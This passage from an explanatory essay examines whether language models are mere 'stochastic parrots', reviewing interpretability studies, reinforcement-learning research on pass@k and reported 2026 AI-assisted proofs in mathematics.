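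When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. People explain addition this way in the text Claude was trained on, but the researchers found no sign that the network had used that method. So a model's account of its own method is poor evidence of what happens inside it, whether the account sounds thoughtful or silly.

A model can also use both an intermediate step and a shortcut to produce a single answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. So the model used the intermediate step, but the researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skipped it.

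Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. These examples show that a large language model can plan and use intermediate steps, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a less flattering account of how models do arithmetic. They studied four pretrained models, including two sizes of Llama 3, on short problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the answer changed. The components they identified in the smaller Llama model accounted for 96 percent of its performance on these problems.

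Within those components, about 1.5 percent of the neurons in each of the later layers did most of the arithmetic, and most of these followed a narrow rule. One neuron responded to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others followed different rules, such as responding when the first number was even. Each rule slightly favoured many answers, and their combined effect favoured 158 most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

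The researchers matched 91 percent of the important neurons to such rules, then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, and on other problems it fell less. Accuracy did not fall further because several rules support each answer. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they supported the right answer too weakly.

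Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise their answers nor follow a robust algorithm. This counts against the idea that a model must learn the proper method to predict well, but the models are also far from parroting. If one rule narrows the answer to the 150s and another requires it to end in 8, only 158 is left, even if that sum never appeared in the training text. Claude's two calculations for 36 + 59 combine in much the same way. Such rules cover particular ranges, so they don't extend to ever longer numbers as carrying does. That fits the failures on long multiplication in earlier behavioural tests.

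The researchers chose the categories of rule themselves and acknowledge that people tend to find the patterns they can recognise. They also note that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads each digit separately might learn something closer to the schoolbook method. The researchers suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or design, which is a broad conclusion to draw from four base models that answered without writing out any steps.

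### Orbits without Newton

Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained this with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the force law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

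Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws should have needed few examples, because force follows from the masses and the distance. But this model's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and it found a different formula each time. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and left out the distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

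The odd formulas don't necessarily mean that the model contains five laws of gravity, because a program that searches for a formula will return one even when the predictions follow no simple law. But the model clearly had no single law that it could apply to the new task.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the models further on a few examples, and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same board got the same label. The transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. In another test, a model had to output the full board. Its boards often had wrong squares but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The researchers think such models recover only as much of the board as they need to find legal moves.

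This doesn't contradict the interventions by Li and colleagues, which showed that a model uses its internal board to choose legal moves. The model might not use that board for an unrelated task. Its activations also contain traces of the order of moves, and it may link a few random labels to those instead.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure on orbits to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token. The model therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and did so only roughly. In its internal map of space, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues trained new models on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, with small errors added so that the models would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

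What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. Probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when a model could use the last 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly when it could use only the last two. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which calculates the next position from a planet's current position and velocity, but they make it hard to fit a curve. The evidence comes only from probes, without interventions. A probe recovered the force fairly well even from the model that fitted ellipses, with a score of about 0.9 out of 1, so related quantities are hard to tell apart with probes.

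Fitting ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately than applying Newton's law, because small errors in the data affected it less. The argument that good prediction requires a model of the world therefore needs a qualification. Training favours whichever model predicts best on the training task, which may not be the one that works elsewhere. If a second sun were added, for example, ellipses would no longer describe the orbits, although Newton's law would still apply.

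### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) approached the same question from outside the models, by asking for text that surface patterns should make very unlikely. They tested what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, the view that surface syntax, statistics about which symbols occur together, and similar patterns can explain everything a model does. They described invented languages in English, without examples of the correct output, and collected 50 responses per task.

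The study used GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3, the open model OLMo 2, and Llama 3, which was the only base model. It ran Qwen3 both with and without a written chain of thought. All four were well behind the best models of late 2026.

In the story tasks, the prompt listed pairs of letters that rarely occur in English. One version asked for a story in a language built from these pairs. Another included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. A model that only echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both. The table gives the rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs in a typical response, after the researchers had removed comments and other extra text:

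| Model | No list, English story | List in prompt, English story | List in prompt, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

The small rise in the middle column suggests that some echoing happens, but echoing can't account for the last column. Llama 3 hardly used the pairs in any version, and the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish its responses to the two prompts that contained the list.

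In another pair of tasks, the models had to add a second, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", next to each main verb. When the instructions also required the second verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs. This goes against a strong tendency in ordinary text for neighbouring verbs to fit together.

The translation tasks are the hardest to explain by surface patterns. In one, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copied "-qw" would turn a past event into a future one. The task had about 15 such rules that all had to work together. The harder version had about 17, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt.

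On the easier task, every model's answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were, but copying pieces of the prompt could also achieve that. On the harder task, where copying doesn't help, a typical response from Qwen3 with written reasoning scored 0.65 out of 1 for similarity to the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 with written reasoning also translated some passages exactly. These exact translations matter more than the averages, because a model could hardly produce one without keeping track of what each symbol stood for.

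Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models had probably not seen the tasks before. The results rule out memorised answers and simple echoing, and make it very unlikely that statistics of neighbouring symbols could explain the best translations. The results are weaker evidence about pretraining alone. Zimmerman and colleagues extend their conclusion to base models, but the only one they tested gave the weakest evidence, and the best translations came from a model trained to write out its reasoning.

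The hypothesis Zimmerman and colleagues reject is also narrower than what many people mean by "stochastic parrot", and it is not Bender's claim about missing meaning. They admit that there is no sharp line between superficial and abstract patterns, and that they can't say how the models represented the rules because they tested only outputs.

### What could favour either side

Trained models contain both structure they rely on and shortcuts, and the balance depends on the task and the training. The network that learned to add on a clock face used a general method almost entirely, while the Llama models did ordinary arithmetic with many narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that a model trained on Othello predicts moves by combining many heuristics. Structure and shortcuts can overlap in such a model, because it can use narrow rules to work out where the discs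 are and still rely on the resulting representation of the board.

The case for structure would be stronger if researchers found one internal representation that a large language model uses for many tasks, including new ones. Suppose they changed the location a model associates with a city. If its answers about distances to other cities, the local time and flight directions all changed to match, the model would be using something like a map. *MetaOthello* makes the game experiments harder in a related way, by training models on several sets of rules under which the same moves lead to different boards.

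The sceptics' case would be stronger if such changes affected only one kind of answer, since the model would then have separate shortcuts for each kind of question. It would be stronger still if researchers could break down a difficult ability, such as proving unfamiliar theorems, into rules that each work only on problems close to the training data. They could then use those rules to predict which new problems the model would get wrong, and test the predictions.

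## Whether training by reward adds abilities that text did not give

Most experiments on the internals of models studied networks trained only by prediction. The chatbots people use were also trained by reinforcement learning, so an objection based on pretraining may not apply to them. It would still apply if reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable at what it had already learned from text.

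### How a model learns from checked answers

The process is easiest to follow for verifiable tasks, because a program can do the marking. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests on the code. A typical round goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, for example eight. The attempts differ because the program draws each token at random.
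2. The checker gives a reward of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one.
3. The training program scores each attempt against the group. In a common method called GRPO, the score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely, and the tokens in attempts with negative scores less likely.
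5. The changed model makes fresh attempts at the next problems.

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although it most needs to learn from the problems it can't solve.

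In pretraining, a model learns to match text that people wrote. Training by reward instead maximises the model's average reward, so a correct solution gets the same reward whether or not it resembles anything a person has written, and a common mistake gets none if it leads to a wrong answer. But people still supply the problems and the answers or tests. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets as much as a sound argument.

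### Layers on a predictor

In her essay on the parrot metaphor in The Argument, Kelsey Piper calls the idea that AI only predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false but always misleading. To show what a pure predictor does, she asked the base model of GPT-2 who was president in 1880, and it continued her question as if it were a fragment of a history book. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a story about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. Current chatbots follow such instructions and will write deliberately unpredictable text on request. Piper concludes that almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from training after pretraining.

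Much like the people Alexander answered, a reader replied that later training only shifts a predictor's probabilities and that almost all the information is already in the base model.

After training by reward, a language model still outputs probabilities for the next word, but they no longer estimate what people would write, so calling them "predictions" is misleading. Suppose most people who try a certain puzzle begin with the same wrong step. A perfect predictor of their attempts would give that step a high probability, while a model rewarded for solving the puzzle should give it a low one.

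Piper gives the later training stages too much credit. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and she admits it is weak. Larger base models can answer questions when the prompt starts with a few solved examples, as GPT-3 did with arithmetic.

### What base models can do in many attempts

To find out how much reward training adds, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after it. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

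pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1 percent chance per attempt almost always fails on its first try, but over 256 attempts it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Reward training can therefore raise a model's score on single attempts and still reduce the number of problems it ever solves. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average score with 1 attempt | Average score with 256 attempts |
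|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained by reward did better with a few attempts, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

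They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to solutions written by the trained model, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from their base models and stayed within the base models' limits. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did add something, since it improved results at every number of attempts.

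*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides further evidence that reward training can bring out existing abilities. Partly trained versions of the open model OLMo 2 received random rewards. Early versions hardly improved. A later one started at 13.5 percent on simple mathematics problems and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight training runs, four of which reached at least 59 percent. Because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, this version must have learned the mathematics before the rewards began.

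If reward training only brings out abilities the model already had, then the model got them from predicting text, which undermines the claim that text prediction can't teach them. Yet people sometimes cite such results to show that reward training doesn't turn a parrot into a reasoner. In a 2026 experiment on another model, the base version solved 64.5 percent of a set of competition problems on one attempt and 96.2 percent within 256 attempts. A critic who still claims that being a parrot limits what a model can do has to name problems that stay unsolved after both text prediction and reward training.

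### Abilities that appeared during training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem in about one of every eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1, so more practice on it can't improve the score. But that practice keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it lose rare successes on other problems. In one stretch of their training, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

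Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. A few of the gains may be luck, since a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time. They also trained only on problems that had gone unsolved in eight attempts, using a method that lowers the probability of wrong attempts even when all of them are wrong. On the harder tests, this raised pass@256 above the base model's.

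*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a much larger gain, on a family of programming puzzles that a model with 4 billion parameters had never solved. Rewarding only complete solutions would have taught it nothing, so the training began with partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then it suddenly found the key strategy, and by the end it solved nearly all of them. Stopping at step 400 would have made it look as if reward training couldn't teach this skill.

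In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also found gains from longer training. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, using a method called ProRL. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest.

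Cai and colleagues added a little teaching to address groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they showed the model worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then resumed reward training. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. This shows that later training can add abilities, but some of what these models learned came from the teacher's text.

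### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that models differ in what they can do before reward training begins. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled for this by pretraining small models from scratch on invented problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reward training improved the first attempt but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 on longer problems rose by up to 42 percent. Training on problems that were far too hard for the models gave no such gains. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble a lot of pretraining text, which may be why studies that use them find few new abilities.

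*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that we can't tell whether reward training creates abilities unless we know what the base model can do. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each.

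Reward training then did not improve two of the models. The third, a version of Google's Gemma, went from 0 to 48 percent on average. Qu found that before the training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. These rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning. One of the other models also learned from rewards after it had seen 100 worked examples of combined operations. The examples raised its score to 6 percent, and reward training then raised it to 45.

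Researchers also disagree about what counts as new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with scrambled number names and trained three versions of a small model to solve problems in it by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random. All three scored about 80 percent on short problems. After reward training on longer problems, the version trained on both methods had learned when to use each and scored at least 95 percent. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only version at about 50, because neither learned the other method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that rewards select and improve existing strategies but don't create new ones. This may hold for their set-up, but the results on programming puzzles suggest that longer training with partial credit can produce new strategies.

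Greater reliability can make as large a practical difference as a new ability, even if the model learns no new strategy. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a model that can't repair mistakes gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99 percent, it succeeds 13 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on steps a model can already do can build chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. The base model gives every possible text some tiny probability, including the proof, but this doesn't show that it already had the proof, because a program that picks tokens at random also gives every text some probability, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge.

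If the base model sets an upper limit, that limit may also apply only to a single round of training. Once a model reliably solves problems that it used to solve rarely, it may start to solve somewhat harder ones. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became stronger than any human without studying human games. But one side wins every game of Go, so even a beginner playing against itself gets useful rewards, while a model trying to prove a hard theorem can fail every time and learn nothing.

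### The model and the system around it

In a product such as ChatGPT, the software around the language model controls what goes into the prompt, and may check the answers or run the model again. Lin says of a model with added tools that "the predictor is unchanged; the system is not". In one comparison he cites, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about recent facts was 32.6 to 49 percentage points higher when it could use search results.

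How useful a high pass@k is also depends on whether the system has a checker. A base model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt is little use to a student, who won't want to read 256 answers to find a correct one. But if the task is to write a formal proof, a program can check all 256 attempts and reject the bad ones, so the system succeeds 92 percent of the time. Reward training uses the checker to move some of this ability into the model, so that the finished model needs fewer attempts.

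Tools can also do things that extra attempts can't. To find the nationality of a film's director, a system may have to look up the director's name and then search for that name. A system limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model up to five searches and 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions. It answered 77 of them at least once before reward training and 81 afterwards. The researchers call this an expansion of ability, but the trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time if training made no difference. There is stronger evidence that reward training worked better than imitation. A model trained to copy expert searches on the same problems answered 73 questions. It solved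 one that the reward-trained model missed, and missed nine that the reward-trained model solved.

A badly designed system can also waste what a model can do. In a trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnosing patients than doctors who used conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI each made an assessment, and the AI then combined the two. Those doctors scored 82 to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for doctors who used conventional resources.

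In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie accept the parrot metaphor for earlier language models, but not for models that write out their reasoning, test it and revise it. They point out that a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances. They still consider such reasoning brittle, since one wrong step can spoil everything after it. The two kinds of model differ less sharply than they suggest, because Yue and colleagues found base models that also reflected on their own work in some successful attempts.

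Eryk Salvaggio once extended the parrot metaphor to systems of agents, in which several copies of a model work together and check one another, by calling them "stochastic flocks". He has since stopped using the parrot image for them, and explains in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that many people stop listening when they hear the word "parrots" and that he was no longer sure the extension was right. He still defends the 2021 paper, which he reads as a description of how the models produce text and "not an indictment of what the system could do". He thinks serious criticism never depended on the systems being useless, and that problems such as unclear accountability and wasted resources get worse as people combine models. When Bender asked him what he thought these systems could do, he answered that they generate text, code or images that sometimes give people what they asked for.

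A limit on the predictor limits the system only if no other part makes up for it. A calculator can make up for a model's inability to multiply long numbers, provided the model calls it when needed. A checker can't make up for a model that never proposes a right answer, because if *p* is 0, pass@k is 0 for every *k*. The checker also has to be very good when right answers are rare. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Only about 9 percent of the answers it accepts are then correct. Proof checkers make far fewer mistakes than that, but nobody has a checker nearly as reliable for legal advice or business plans, so in those areas the system depends much more on how often the model is right.

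## What the systems have achieved and where they still fall short

In 2026, language models had their greatest successes in mathematics, which also has the most reliable checkers. These results are evidence against the claim that a statistically trained model can never discover anything new. Critics have better evidence in the models' failures at other kinds of work.

### New mathematics as a test

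A model can't have copied a correct solution to an open problem from its training text, because nobody had written one, whereas a high test score may mean only that the answers were in that text. Every step of the solution also has to be right, since one false step can invalidate a proof however well it reads.

Before crediting a model with solving an open problem, people have to check that the problem was open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that the answers were in published papers he hadn't known about. Parmy Olson concluded in her Bloomberg Opinion column *OpenAI’s Latest ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that the models were still "glorified pattern-matching tools". The episode supported her conclusion,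 since GPT-5 had only found other people's answers.

Somebody then has to check the proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements in which each statement *B* is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Checking such a list takes no insight, so a program can do it. Mathematicians rarely write proofs in that much detail, but languages such as Lean, which work on a similar principle, let them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

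### Points at distance one

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A finer grid does better. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, a point in the middle has 12 others at distance 1. Four are in its own row and column, and there are eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². Each pair involves two points, so this grid gives about 6*n* pairs. Grids with more coincidences of this kind reach

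*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* grows too, though extremely slowly, so the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must sink towards 1 for every arrangement of points.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangement gives at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Erdős's grids correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce more pairs at the same distance. Number theorists knew these systems well but were surprised that they were connected to points in the plane.

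OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and gave them to the model, a general-purpose reasoner not built for mathematics. Outside mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. They saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, so they could vouch for the proof but had less evidence of how the model found it.

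Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* includes a sceptical reading by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Most people who worked on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it. In Newport's view, the model patiently extended known techniques in a direction that people had neglected, and such software makes mathematicians more capable, as design software did for architects. Bloom, who reviewed the proof, also gave much of the credit to patience. That patience may well explain why the model found the proof before people did. But the comparison with architects is weak, because an architect using design software still designs the building, whereas people gave this model only the question.

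The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises a different objection, that OpenAI hadn't shown its new model was better than earlier ones. A mathematician had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. This is a fair point about the pace of progress, though anyone who tried the problem after the announcement knew that the conjecture was false, which is a large hint. The objection doesn't support the view that no language model could do such a thing.

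### Unique games

The task in a unique game is to give each variable one of *k* labels. Each rule connects two variables, and the label of one determines the label of the other. If some labelling obeys every rule, it is easy to find. One can pick a label for the first variable, follow the rules from there, and try another label if this leads to a conflict.

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes intractable once even a small share of the rules has to be broken. His conjecture implies that, when *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games whose best labelling obeys 99 percent of the rules from games in which no labelling obeys more than 1 percent. A fast method for doing this would also give fast methods for thousands of famous problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

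Much depended on whether Khot was right. One example is the problem of splitting the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. Researchers had shown that if Khot was right, no efficient method can guarantee more unless all those other problems are easy too.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's proof of the conjecture, together with a version in Lean. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote about the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She knows the existing techniques, so her assessment makes this proof harder to explain as patient use of them than the unit-distance result.

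### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, but it can also be stated in terms of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) gives the simplest version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If every whole number *x* above 1 had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is at most about 550, and that the error at *n* never grows much faster than the square root of *n*.

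On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean long. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. In a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do without guidance than the unit-distance disproof is.

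Other people took about a day to check the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library certified four things:

- The library's statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- Alpöge's files compile without errors.
- The theorem they prove is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

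One of these programs needed 28 minutes for the whole proof, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

Lean rejects faulty steps, so a person or a model can replace them. Without such corrections, if each line had a one-in-a-million chance of an error, the odds against a flawless proof of this length would be about 36 million to one by LeCun's formula for accumulating errors.

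Aaronson meant his title to make fun of the parrot label. He added a note saying so because many people on social media thought he was using the label to belittle the models.

### Exotic spheres

Mathematicians call two spaces the same in a loose sense if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions. The strict sense requires a matching that is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with *y* = *x*³, which matches the number line with itself. This matching is smooth in one direction, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. It therefore fails the strict test, though *y* = *x* passes it.

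The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture stated that any space that is the same as the four-dimensional sphere in the loose sense is also the same in the strict, smooth sense. To disprove it, mathematicians have to find a space that is the same as the sphere in the loose sense but has no smooth matching with it. They can't check every possible matching, so they look for an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that are the same in the strict sense. If the invariant differs between the space and the sphere, no smooth matching exists.

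OpenAI released six papers, dated 4 December 2026, in which an internal model constructs such "exotic" spheres. They total about 465 pages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*. The main paper uses an invariant from knot theory. A separate Lean proof uses a different method to establish that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. It doesn't cover the papers' further argument that there are infinitely many.

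### Whether this is still recombination

Some of the year's other results owe much to earlier work. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, as saying that the heroes of the story were two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas had prepared the way.

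People also prove theorems by combining earlier ideas, and journals publish the results as new, so recombination in this loose sense doesn't usefully limit what a model can achieve. Merely reusing stretches of the training text can't explain a correct proof that connects two fields for the first time.

A computer might also find a counterexample by brute force, trying enormous numbers of candidates without any insight. In July, Alpöge announced that Claude had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought it highly unlikely that Claude had found its counterexample by brute force.

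None of this shows how often the models succeed, because companies publish the problems their models solve and seldom say how many they tried. Romero quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said in August that Astra had tried other major problems without success and was not building new branches of mathematics. One success is enough to refute the claim that a language model can never do something, but anyone who wants to rely on a model also needs to know about its failures.

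### What people expected

In January 2026, the logician Joel David Hamkins said that the models gave him "basically zero" help with mathematics. The same month, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that they were at about the level of contest problems. Four months later, Litt helped check the unit-distance proof. The later results don't show that Hamkins was wrong, since he was describing his own experience, but they do show how quickly such a description can go out of date.

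Language models can write convincing proofs with fundamental errors, but next-word prediction is a poor explanation of those errors. Vels (2026) gave that explanation in *AI in math*, a late June article about the concerns of Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven. According to the article, models don't reason like mathematicians because they predict which word, symbol or formula is likely to come next. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses the models a lot, still found passages where an extra assumption had slipped in unnoticed, as he reported in October in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. But models that produce their text in the same way also wrote correct proofs, including one that experts had checked a month before Vels's article. Portegies himself was more careful, saying that he didn't see AI developing fundamentally new concepts "just yet".

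Few people expected the Riemann proof so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10 percent chance that, by the end of the year, anyone would solve another of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

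These forecasts were about timing, and an event with a 10 percent chance sometimes happens. They aren't evidence against the parrot objection, because the forecasters didn't base them on it. But someone who accepted the objection and expected no such proof at all would have been further off than the forecasters.

### Work outside mathematics

Results in physics are similar when the question is precise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. The model got the right final answer on 49, for less than 3 dollars each on average. Several of its answers were at first marked wrong because they differed from human solutions that turned out to contain errors. A system that only reproduced what a physicist would probably write should have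 had trouble with those calculations.

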